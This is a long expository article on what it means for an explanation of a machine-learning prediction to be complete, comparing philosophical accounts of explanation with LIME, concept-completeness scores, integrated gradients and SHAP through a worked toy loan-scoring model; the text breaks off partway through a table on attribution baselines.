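# What makes an explanation of a machine-learning prediction complete

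## What does explaining a prediction involve, and what can be left out?

An explanation of a machine-learning prediction is an account, meant for a person, of why a trained computer system gave a particular output. Programmers run a procedure that fits a rule to past examples, such as a rule for deciding loan applications, instead of writing the rule themselves. The result may contain millions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, lists advertising, film and book recommendations, and mortgage qualification among the tasks at which such systems have succeeded. The people who receive the outputs often want to know where they came from, and so do the engineers. Every explanation leaves something out, and researchers disagree about how much it may omit and still count as complete.

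The model is the trained system whose output someone wants to explain. For this purpose, one can treat it as a function that turns an input into an output. A feature is one input variable, such as an applicant's income. The prediction is the model's output for a given input, even if it isn't about the future, as when a model labels a photograph "spider".

A local explanation covers one output (why did this applicant get the loan?). A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs (how does the lender's model treat applicants in general?). *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviews what philosophy and psychology have found about explanation. Miller concentrates on local explanations, which he also calls "everyday" explanations, and distinguishes them from the more general relationships that scientists look for. He calls the person who receives an explanation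 the explainee.

### A small loan model

Suppose a lender's model has three yes/no features: A, a steady income; B, low debt; and C, a long credit history. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model computes

score = 2A + B + 2BC

and the lender approves the loan at a score of 3 or more. A steady income is worth 2 points and low debt 1 point. The last term is a product, so it adds its 2 points only when the applicant has both low debt and a long credit history. The applicant whose case needs explaining has all three features and scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Three yes/no features allow eight different inputs:

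| A: steady income | B: low debt | C: long credit history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 5 | approve (the applicant) |
| yes | yes | no | 3 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | decline |
| yes | no | no | 2 | decline |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 1 | decline |
| no | no | yes | 0 | decline |
| no | no | no | 0 | decline |

Everybody who gets a loan has low debt, but low debt alone earns only 1 point. A long credit history adds 2 points for a person with low debt and nothing for a person with high debt, so its value depends on the person's debt. Features also act in combination in real models, which is one of their awkward properties. But real models are much larger, and a table for even thirty yes/no features would need more than a billion rows.

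Explanations of predictions come in a handful of forms:

- Feature scores assign each feature a number for its share in the output, for instance so many of the applicant's 5 points to income and so many to debt.
- A proxy model is a simpler model that an analyst builds to imitate the original, such as "approve anyone with low debt", which agrees with the loan model on seven of the eight inputs.
- A rule states a condition under which the output follows: given a steady income and low debt, the lender approves.
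- A counterfactual describes a changed input and what would have come of it: with high debt, the same applicant would have scored 2 and the lender would have declined.
- A highlighted image region, or salience map, marks the part of a picture that mattered most to the output, which researchers can find by covering one patch after another and watching the output change.
- A text explanation puts the reasons into ordinary sentences.

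The rule about income and debt leaves out credit history, and the counterfactual about debt doesn't show what happens to a person without a steady income. Whether these omissions are defects depends on what one thinks an explanation must do, which philosophers were debating long before lenders used machine-learning models.

### Laws, causes and the ideal text

Much of the modern argument starts with *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948). One of its examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly, then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass first, and the glass expands, giving the mercury more room, so the column drops. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass, and the column rises.

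Hempel and Oppenheim sort the sentences of this account into two groups. Some describe the conditions of the case: the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, and it is now in hot water. Others state general laws about how mercury and glass expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the column will first fall and then rise. On their view, an explanation is a deduction of the event from laws and conditions. The sentences must be true and empirically testable, and the deduction must need at least one of the laws.

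Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served to predict what it explains, since the same deduction, made before the event, would have been a prediction. Most everyday explanations fail this test. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" contains no laws and too few conditions for anyone to have forecast the accident from it. They call such accounts incomplete. They are lenient where the missing parts are easy to supply, as when someone says a sugar lump vanished because it was put in hot tea, and less so where no one knows how to supply them, as when a critic traces the oddities of an artist's work to a neurosis.

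The loan decision fits their pattern unusually well. The scoring formula and the threshold serve as the laws, the applicant's three answers are the conditions, and approval follows by arithmetic. The formula applies only to one lender's decisions, so it is hardly a law of nature, but it plays the same role in the deduction. "We approved you because your debt is low" is incomplete in the same way as the burst tyre explanation, since low debt alone scores 1, which is not enough for approval.

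Deduction turned out to be too weak a requirement, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the standard counterexamples. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the shadow's length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, using the same angle and laws, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gives the example of John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so we can deduce that Jones will not. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the pills are not the reason he doesn't become pregnant. An obvious diagnosis is that the deductions about the pole's height and Jones fail as explanations because they do not cite causes.

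The philosopher Lewis holds in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, though not necessarily all of it. His example is also a road accident. An icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car together produce a crash. Each has causes of its own, such as the upbringing that made the driver reckless, and those have causes in turn. There are also causes between these and the crash. The corner and the oncoming car led to a swerve, the swerve on ice with a bald tyre led to a skid, and the skid led the drunk driver to brake, which made things worse. When one person blames the tyre and another the drink, Lewis thinks they agree about the history and differ only over which part of it stands out for their purposes.

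Lewis calls the entire truth about such a history the "whole explanation", and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey it. All feasible answers to why-questions are partial, and only a "fuzzy line" separates enough from not enough. By contrast, "Professor Plum" can be a complete answer to the question of who committed the murder. More information does not always make an explanation better. Lewis's list of the ways an explanation can disappoint includes giving people too little information, a sort they did not want, or more than they can handle.

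According to Lewis, a deduction of Hempel and Oppenheim's kind completes one set of jointly sufficient causes and nothing else. Other sets lie further back in the causal history, and the questioner may care about those instead. Hempel had compared a vague causal statement to a note that treasure is hidden somewhere, which is useful but is not the treasure itself. Lewis replies that causal information is more like treasure scattered over the sea floor by a shipwreck, where each coin is worth having but nobody will ever collect them all.

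Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, had already found a way to keep the laws without requiring anyone to state them. He imagines an ideal text for each event. If the event has causes, the text describes every link in the causal network leading to it, along with the laws behind each link, the derivation of those laws from theory, and the mechanisms at work, at every level of description. The text is infinitely long if time has no beginning or is infinitely divisible, and nobody will ever write it down in any case. The explanations people actually give are pieces of information about this text. Someone who says that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock beside it contains uranium conveys one central feature of the ideal text, which would also cover radioactivity, the decay of nuclei and how Geiger counters work.

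On this view, there is no sharp boundary between explaining and failing to explain. A statement is more explanatory the more uncertainty it removes about the ideal text. Railton admits the embarrassing consequence that "the ideal text has more than a hundred words in English" counts as slightly explanatory, because it removes a little uncertainty. He still thinks the ideal is useful, even though it is out of reach. He argues that scientists aim to be able to produce any part of the text on demand, and that they provide whichever part the occasion calls for.

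The ideal text may be a poor standard for judging explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers an economic explanation with an enormously complicated set of underlying physical facts, and questions whether conveying more of the physics would improve it. Railton's text covers every level of description, so the text for the loan approval would include the electrical charges in the lender's processor. An applicant given a page of those measurements would know more about the causal history but would not understand the decision any better. Railton can reply that a considerate explainer would withhold the page, but then something other than the ideal text determines what the applicant should be told.

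### Where an explanation may stop

Lewis and Railton differ over laws, but on either account anyone can keep extending a causal explanation, with no obvious place to stop. The lender approved the loan because the score was 5. The score was 5 because the applicant has all three features and because of the points the formula assigns to them. If the lender fitted the formula to old repayment records, then a steady income is worth 2 points partly because of what is in those records, which in turn depends on whom loan officers chose to lend to years ago.

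People nevertheless feel that some explanations are complete. *How people detect incomplete explanations* proposes that people judge an explanation complete when they can fit it into a single mental model, and incomplete when they have to keep several in mind. If so, a chain (A causes B, and B causes C) should seem more complete than an account in which A separately causes B and C, or in which A and B each cause C. Two experiments supported this prediction. But the result concerns an explanation's structure, and a chain can omit as much of the causal history as a branching account, so feeling that an explanation is complete is a poor guide to what it leaves out.

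Unlike the full account of a car crash, the full account of a model's prediction is finite and can be written down, if everybody agrees to leave out the hardware and the training. Gilpin and colleagues define completeness as accurate description of a system's operation, and a description is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system in more situations. They point out that disclosing every parameter and mathematical operation always achieves perfect completeness. For the loan model, this takes one line. For ResNet, a popular neural network (a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units) that classifies images, they give figures of about 50 million parameters and about 10 billion operations for a single picture. Nobody could take that in, and few would ask for it, since Miller reports that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event.

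Calling an explanation complete therefore requires a standard for what it must achieve, which determines whether an omission matters. Work on machine learning offers at least five such standards. Each leads to a different question about what the lender tells the applicant who scored 5.

| Standard: a complete explanation... | Question about the explanation of the approval |
|---|---|
| predicts the system | Could a person who has read it work out the lender's decision on other applicants? |
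| sums to the output | Do the points it assigns to income, debt and credit history add up to the score of 5, less some baseline score? |
| guarantees the output | Do the features it names secure approval whatever the remaining features are? |
| answers the question | Does it tell the applicant what he or she actually wanted to know, for instance why the lender approved rather than declined? |
| serves the task | Can the person who receives it do what they need it for, such as checking the decision for a mistake? |

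## Does a complete explanation let people predict what the system will do?

The lender's formula meets the prediction standard because anyone who has read "score = 2A + B + 2BC, approve at 3 or more" can work out the decision on any applicant. Gilpin and colleagues measure completeness by the number of situations in which people can anticipate what the system will do. An accurate account of a single approval could still rank low on this measure, because it doesn't help people predict the decision on the next applicant.

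Gilpin and colleagues' definition doesn't specify whether a person or a computer must be able to predict the system's behavior, though. Even with a full printout of ResNet, an image classifier, a person doing one operation a second would need more than 300 years to predict the label of a single picture. A computer can do it quickly, but only by running the system again. Full disclosure therefore makes the system predictable for a computer but not for an unaided person. Gilpin and colleagues see this conflict between completeness and interpretability as the main challenge for the field.

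Shorter explanations need some test of how much they capture. Gilpin and colleagues found four kinds of evaluation in the literature:

- **Against the original model.** The evaluator runs a proxy model and the original on the same inputs and compares the outputs.
- **On a substitute task.** Some explanations don't produce outputs, so the evaluator checks another property. For instance, the evaluator can compare a salience map with the changes in output that come from covering each part of the picture in turn.
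- **By detecting biased models.** Researchers train several versions of a network on pictures with the class name printed across them, and the printed name is more reliable in some versions than in others. A good explanation should reveal which networks rely on the text instead of the picture.
- **By people.** People judge whether an explanation is reasonable, or use it to predict the model's output or to spot its biases.

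They match these evaluations to three types of explanation:

| What the explanation covers | Example | Suggested evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Processing: why this input led to this output | a proxy model or salience map | original model; substitute task |
| Representation: what information the network contains | the role of one neuron or layer | substitute task; detecting biases |
| Explanations that the system produces itself | a network trained to write a "because" sentence | people; detecting biases |

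When a system writes its own explanations, people's judgements of whether they are reasonable are hard to interpret. An explanation may seem strange because the model decides badly or because the text generator describes a sensible decision badly, and a reasonable explanation may accompany a decision that the model reached by unreasonable rules. Asking people to predict the model's outputs avoids part of this problem, because the evaluator can check the predictions against the actual outputs.

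### Proxy models and LIME

The most direct test of completeness is to compare an explanation's predictions with the original model's, but only some explanations, such as proxy models, produce predictions. The agreement between a proxy's outputs and the original's is called fidelity. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method for building proxy models, in *Why Should I Trust You?* They accept that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model. They ask instead for local fidelity, meaning that the proxy behaves like the model near the input in question.

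For a text classifier, LIME works as follows:

1. It describes the message by which words are present.
2. It makes many altered copies by removing words at random, and runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original message and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Close copies count for more.
4. It fits a proxy g, a weighted sum over a few words, to the model's outputs.

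In symbols, with f for the original model, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum measures how much the proxy's outputs differ from the model's near the input. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and in the text experiments it rules out any proxy that uses more than a fixed number of words.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that separates online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier labeled 94% of the test messages correctly. But LIME showed that for one message it was relying on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A list of a few words doesn't let people predict how the classifier will label messages in general, so the explanation is far from complete, but it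 was enough to show that the accuracy figure couldn't be trusted.

LIME can't explain some kinds of behaviour. If a model labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro", the presence or absence of patches of the picture can't explain the label, because the tone is everywhere. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful weighted sum. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the proxy's faithfulness on the altered copies and showing the estimate to the user.

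Yang, Du and Hu (2019) argue in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* that a proxy built after the fact never has full fidelity, because it usually works differently from its target. A model simple enough to serve as its own explanation, such as a short set of decision rules, does have full fidelity in their view. They distinguish fidelity from persuasibility, their word for how comprehensible and useful people find an explanation. But researchers usually measure a proxy's fidelity by comparing its predictions with the target's, and the loan model shows how much that comparison can miss.

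### What a fidelity figure hides

Suppose an analyst who can't see the lender's formula proposes the proxy 2A + 2B + C, with the same threshold of 3. It has no product term, so a long credit history always earns 1 point. The proxy matches the lender's decision on seven of the eight inputs. It fails for an applicant with a steady income, high debt and a long credit history, who scores 3 on the proxy and 2 on the model, and so is approved by the proxy but declined by the lender.

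That input differs by one feature from the applicant whose approval needs explaining. The proxy is right on three of the four inputs that consist of the applicant and the three one-feature variations. If the applicant wants to know whether taking on more debt would endanger the loan, the proxy gives the wrong answer, and the applicant couldn't tell this from its global fidelity of 88%.

Two other proxies are useful for comparison. One is the rule "approve anyone with low debt". The other is 2A + 3B + 2C − 2, a weighted sum and a constant fitted to the model's scores on just the applicant and the three neighbours, much as LIME does with a narrow neighbourhood.

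| Proxy | Decisions matched on all 8 inputs | Decisions matched on the applicant and 3 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 2A + 2B + C, approve at 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Approve anyone with low debt | 7 | 4 |
| 2A + 3B + 2C − 2, approve at 3 | 8 | 4 |

The low-debt rule has the same global fidelity as 2A + 2B + C and perfect local fidelity. Its only mistake is to predict approval for people with low debt but neither a steady income nor a long credit history, whom the lender declines. They are two changes away from the applicant, so the local figure doesn't include them. The rule would work well enough for this applicant, but a friend in that position who relied on it would wrongly expect approval.

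A fidelity figure also depends on which inputs go into the average. The table counts each input once, but some kinds of applicant are more common than others. If 40% of applicants had a steady income, high debt and a long credit history, 2A + 2B + C would agree with the lender on only 60% of applications. An explanation can also fail completely on rare inputs with hardly any effect on the average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, warns that an account of average behaviour may miss an internal pathway that only unusual or adversarial inputs activate, which can matter a great deal for safety.

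Shrinking the neighbourhood further doesn't solve this. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that LIME's proxy can degenerate as σ approaches zero, and they proposed a modified method to prevent it. The loan model suggests why a neighbourhood can be too small. Every other input differs from the applicant by at least one change, so a sufficiently narrow neighbourhood contains only the applicant, and "Everybody scores 5" then has perfect local fidelity.

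The proxy 2A + 3B + 2C − 2 raises a more serious difficulty because it gets every decision right but is wrong about how the model works. If the "situations" in Gilpin and colleagues' definition are lending decisions, the proxy is as complete as the lender's own formula. Yet it adds 2 points for a long credit history even if the person has high debt, while the model adds nothing. A person with a steady income and neither of the other features scores 2 on the model and 0 on the proxy. The threshold hides this difference because both scores lead to a refusal. The proxy therefore anticipates the model's decisions without describing the model accurately, although the definition treats the two as one thing.

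### Separating truth from coverage

*Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (Singh, Cyras and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether the statements in an explanation are true of the model from how much of the model's behaviour they cover. Under its definitions, explaining is sound if the model behaves as the explanations describe, and complete if explanations can be given for the model's outputs on any inputs. Both are properties of a way of explaining, applied across many inputs, so a single explanation can't be complete in this sense.

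They define at least one formal metric of each property for each of three forms of explanation (feature importance, counterfactuals and rules), but they do not rank methods. They argue that explanations are correct to the extent that they do well on these metrics, so correctness comes in degrees and has several parts.

The loan model shows that an explanation can have some of these properties but not others. The rule "given a steady income and low debt, the lender approves" is sound, since both inputs that fit the condition lead to approval, but it doesn't apply to the other six. Adding three more rules covers every input: approve given low debt and a long credit history, decline given high debt, and decline given neither a steady income nor a long credit history. The proxy 2A + 2B + C also covers every input, but it gets one decision wrong.

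A lender might explain each decision by naming one feature whose change would reverse it. These counterfactual explanations are all true, but they exist for only seven of the eight inputs. An applicant with none of the three features needs two changes to get a loan, more than any other applicant, and so gets no explanation. The method is therefore sound but incomplete.

An explanation can be complete in Singh and colleagues' sense without being complete in Gilpin and colleagues'. A lender could tell every successful applicant "your score was at least 3" and everybody else "your score was below 3". These statements are true and available for every input, but they don't help anyone anticipate a decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) defines completeness more as Gilpin and colleagues do, as how well an explanation generalises to other examples,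 and defines soundness as truthfulness to the model. According to the paper, counterfactual methods generally favour soundness, while methods that summarise data into a score for each feature give up some soundness for generality.

For a single rule, the trade-off is between coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of inputs that meet the rule's condition, and precision is the share of those inputs for which the rule gives the model's output. The rule about income and debt has 25% coverage and 100% precision. The rule "Given low debt, the lender approves" has 50% coverage but only 75% precision. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) proposes controlling a rule's completeness by setting a minimum for both numbers. This is sensible in practice, but it again uses one word for both truth and coverage.

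A similar test works for explanations that aren't rules. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) describes it in a catalogue of evaluation methods and credits it to Dasgupta and colleagues. The evaluator finds other inputs that receive the same explanation and counts how many also receive the same prediction. If the lender gave "steady income" as the reason for its decision to all four people who have one, two of them would have a loan and two would not.

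One can also measure coverage over the parts of a model instead of its inputs. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) treats a model as a graph of connected components and asks for a valid description of each component and of the ways they combine. It measures coverage separately for components and combinations, according to how much of each has been described. An analyst who correctly described the terms 2A, B and 2BC, but not that the model adds them, would have explained all the components and none of the combination. The false proxy 2A + 3B + 2C − 2, which passed the test of decisions, would fail this standard. Meeting the standard requires someone to examine the model's internals and describe all of them.

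### Can the output be recovered from concepts?

Few people could follow an explanation of an image classifier component by component or pixel by pixel. They would prefer one based on concepts, such as wheels, stripes or grass. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) addresses a weakness in earlier methods that rate how important each concept is to a class of pictures. Ten concepts may all get high ratings and still be far from enough to account for the predictions. The paper therefore defines the completeness of a set of concepts as how well the predictions can be recovered from those concepts alone.

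They split the network at one of its intermediate layers. The earlier part turns a picture into a long list of numbers, the layer's activations, and the later part turns those into a prediction. A concept is a direction in the space of activations, and a picture's concept scores measure how closely its parts point in each concept's direction. Yeh and colleagues discard the activations and keep only the concept scores. They train a small neural network to convert the scores back into activations, pass these to the original later part, and record how often the final label is right. The completeness score is

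(accuracy from concepts − accuracy of random guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of random guessing)

with the best possible conversion in the numerator. If random guessing gets 10% of labels right, the model 90% and the concepts 70%, the score is 60/80, or 0.75. A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they do as well as the full model.

The score applies to a set of concepts as a whole and can't be calculated by scoring each concept separately and adding the results. Yeh and colleagues show this with a model whose output depends on whether an odd or even number of its inputs are "yes", where each input is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Someone who knows all but one of the inputs can still only guess the output, so the score is 0. Adding the last input raises it to 1. A low score therefore doesn't show that the concepts found so far are irrelevant.

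The loan model shows the same pattern in a milder form. If its three features are the concepts, its decisions are the labels, and all eight inputs are equally common, low debt alone recovers seven of the eight decisions, for a score of 0.75. Adding either income or credit history doesn't change the score, but adding both raises it to 1.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends using the completeness score to check for missing concepts. If the score is too low, users should label more concepts that might be relevant. Yeh and colleagues caution that if the concepts score well but make no sense to people, the network may be relying on other concepts that are hard to explain. Their method for discovering concepts therefore rewards both completeness and concepts whose closest example patches are similar to one another, and it penalises concepts that resemble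 each other.

### From reconstruction to completeness

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, connect concept completeness to a quantity that is easier to measure. Many methods for discovering concepts have an encoder, which turns a layer's activations into concept values, and a decoder, which approximately reconstructs the activations from those values. Kůr and colleagues define three root-mean-square errors, each the square root of the average squared discrepancy over the inputs.

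- Reconstruction error (RE) compares the original activations with the rebuilt ones.
- Fidelity error (FE) compares the model's outputs with those it gives when the rebuilt activations replace the originals.
- Model completeness error (MCE) is the smallest error that any function at all could achieve in computing the model's outputs from the concept values.

They prove that

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE

where L limits how much the later part of the model can magnify a change in the activations. The first inequality holds because the decoder followed by the later part of the model is itself one way of computing outputs from concepts, and the best way can't be worse. The second holds because the output error can be at most L times the error in the activations.

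A version of the loan model has all three errors. Its first stage computes 2A, B and 2BC, and its second stage adds them up. The concepts are the income points and the debt points, so the encoder drops 2BC. The decoder replaces it with 0.5, its average over the eight inputs. The reconstruction error is about 0.87, and the fidelity error is the same because the second stage adds the mistake directly to the score. L is √3 for a sum of three numbers, so the theorem guarantees only that the fidelity error is at most 1.5.

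A better function of the two concepts, income and debt, adds 1 point for people with low debt, which is their average bonus from credit history, and nothing for anyone else. Its error is about 0.71. No other function of income and debt has a lower error, so this is the model completeness error, and the chain of inequalities is 0.71 ≤ 0.87 ≤ 1.5.

Kůr and colleagues measured the gaps on ResNet-50, a version of ResNet trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The inequalities held for all five kinds of encoder and decoder they tried, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its guaranteed maximum just before the final layer, and about a tenth at an earlier point. Reconstruction error therefore gives a safe but very cautious bound on fidelity error, partly because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output. Replacing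 the decoder and the model's own final stage with specially fitted functions reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%, so it was a fair stand-in for the best recovery they could find.

The guarantee requires L to be finite, although perfect reconstruction implies perfect concept completeness even when it isn't. All the errors are also defined over one distribution of inputs, so a small error on ImageNet photographs does not imply a small error on medical scans.

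The framework also measures success differently from Yeh and colleagues' score, which compares predictions with the correct labels and keeps the later part of the original network in place. Kůr and colleagues compare predictions with the model's actual outputs, including its mistakes, and allow any function from concepts to outputs. This better tests whether the concepts contain information about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't limit how complex the function can be. A "concept" that was just the loan score under another name would have a model completeness error of zero.

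### Why recoverable does not mean used

Even sensible concepts can recover an output without playing any part in producing it. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that if there is one yes/no concept and the model's output is also yes or no, the part of Yeh and colleagues' score that depends on the concept reduces to how well the concept's value predicts the output. The calculation uses no information about how the model reached its decision. For low debt in the loan model, the result is again 7/8.

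Suppose everybody with low debt has a savings account and nobody with high debt does. "Has a savings account" now correctly predicts seven of the eight decisions, just as low debt does, even though the lender's formula has no term for savings. The same problem can affect concepts found inside a network. A layer may carry information about savings because having savings is correlated with debt, even though the later layers don't use that information.

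We need an intervention to decide between these possibilities. Giving an applicant a savings account without changing their debt would leave the loan score the same, but changing only the debt would change the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* applies the same reasoning to a network's internal variables, because a set of concepts can appeal to people without mediating the network's behaviour. Its completeness test keeps the variables named in the explanation and replaces all the others with values drawn from a baseline distribution. If the behaviour persists, the explanation is approximately complete for that behaviour and that choice of replacements.

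Passing such a test wouldn't show that a person can predict the model. Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees do not show that people would find the concepts meaningful or could use them to simulate the model's predictions. In their experiments, as in Yeh and colleagues' score, a computer does the recovering, often with a fitted function that nobody has to understand.

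## Is an explanation complete when its parts add up to the output?

A lender could account in full for a single decision by showing where each point of an applicant's score of 5 came from, rather than helping people predict other decisions. Feature scores give this kind of account. They count as complete if they add up to the model's output, which can be checked without human subjects or a second model.

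Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, state the test as an axiom. An attribution method takes a model f, an input x and a baseline x′, and gives each feature i a contribution aᵢ. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as an all-black picture for an image classifier. Attribution completeness requires

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

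They include a baseline because people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

The axiom puts contributions in the same units as the output. If income gets 2, it accounts for 2 of the applicant's points, and a negative number would mean points lost. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the axiom on this ground. The axiom also makes it meaningful to express contributions as percentages of the score. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, and found that for one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%.

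But the test is easy to pass. An explanation could credit all 5 points to income, or 5/3 to each feature. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes an older method for decision trees that passes the test but can give a feature a smaller contribution after the model is changed to rely on that feature more. So a method also needs a principle for dividing the total among the features.

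### Two ways to divide five points

An obvious candidate for a feature's contribution is the gradient, which is how steeply the output rises as the feature increases. Sundararajan and colleagues show where it fails. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though x is the only reason the output isn't 0. Their method, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

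IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the line, and the formula multiplies it by the distance the feature moves. On each tiny step, the output changes by the sum, over the features, of gradient times distance moved. Adding up the steps shows that the contributions sum to the total change in output. This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it requires f to be differentiable almost everywhere, as most neural networks are. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the contributions add up and to use more steps if they don't.

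For the loan model, the baseline is an applicant with none of the three features, and A, B and C rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient of 2A + B + 2BC with respect to A is always 2. For B it is 1 + 2C, which rises from 1 to 3 and averages 2. For C it is 2B, which rises from 0 to 2 and averages 1. Integrated gradients therefore assigns 2 to income, 2 to debt and 1 to credit history, for a total of 5.

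The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a group of players, reaches the same answer by another route. Start from the baseline, switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and record how much each switch adds. Then average over every possible order. Income adds 2 in any order. Low debt adds 1 if it comes before credit history and 3 if it comes after, for an average of 2. Credit history adds nothing before low debt and 2 after it, for an average of 1. In symbols, with v(S) for the score when only the features in the set S have switched and n for the number of features,

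φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In any single order the switches take the score from 0 to 5, so the additions sum to 5, and so do their averages. Game theorists call this property efficiency.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation methods, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the Shapley value to assign each feature a contribution, and these contributions plus a baseline add up to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. SHAP's usual baseline is the model's average output, so the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and that average. Lundberg and Lee show that only one additive method has local accuracy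 and two further properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, that feature's contribution can't shrink.

This uniqueness depends on which properties one asks for, and integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs, the first number is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the whole output of 1. The Shapley value gives each number a half, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have changed from the baseline. Both sets of attributions add up exactly to the output, and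 Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either one.

Both methods also evaluate the model at inputs that may never occur. Integrated gradients, for example, evaluates it for an applicant with half a steady income. If the lender's program computed 2B²C instead of 2BC, every real applicant's score would stay the same, since 1² is 1 and 0² is 0, but integrated gradients would now give debt about 2.33 and credit history about 0.67. The Shapley value wouldn't change, because it only switches features fully between their baseline and input values. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the Shapley value's mixtures of input and baseline can be very unlike anything in the training data.

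### The sum is right and the list misleads

Suppose the applicant wants to know what would happen if one feature changed.

| Feature lost | Its contribution | New score | Actual drop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: steady income | 2 | 3 | 2 | approve |
| B: low debt | 2 | 2 | 3 | decline |
| C: long credit history | 1 | 3 | 2 | approve |

The list gives income and debt equal weight, yet the loan would still be approved if the applicant lost the income, but not if they lost the low debt. An applicant who subtracted debt's 2 points from 5 would expect a score of 3 and an approval. The drops in score from losing each feature separately sum to 7, because the 2 bonus points for combining low debt with a long credit history disappear when either feature is lost, so adding the drops counts them twice. Those points are counted only once in the attributions, with half given to each feature.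 An applicant who takes on more debt therefore loses debt's 2 points and also the 1 point credited to credit history, a further loss that the list gave no reason to expect.

The list, read as a formula, is 2A + 2B + C, which is the proxy that approved an applicant whom the lender declines. The attributions for this applicant would be the same under the proxy and the real model, so nobody could tell from them which one the lender uses.

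We can also choose which output to divide up. Sundararajan and colleagues consider attribution completeness clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, as with an insurance premium, and not just to pick a label. But the lender uses the score only to approve or decline. If we code approval as 1 and decline as 0 and compute Shapley values for the decision itself, debt gets 2/3 and the other two features get 1/6 each. These values sum to 1, so they are as complete as the first set, and they show much more clearly that this loan depends on low debt.

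Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show the same problem in a model of heart disease. They plotted SHAP values for age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The values rose with age, so a doctor would naturally conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. But when the researchers increased only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. Each SHAP value generally depends on all the features, so changing the age also changes the contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise. A plot for age alone doesn't show those changes.

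### Compared with whom?

So far the baseline has been an applicant with none of the three features. The lender could equally use a different applicant as the baseline, or the average of all eight possible inputs. For the average, integrated gradients starts from ½ on each feature. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the same result in every row below.

| Baseline | Baseline score | A: income | B: debt | C: credit history | Sum |
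|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Low debt only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
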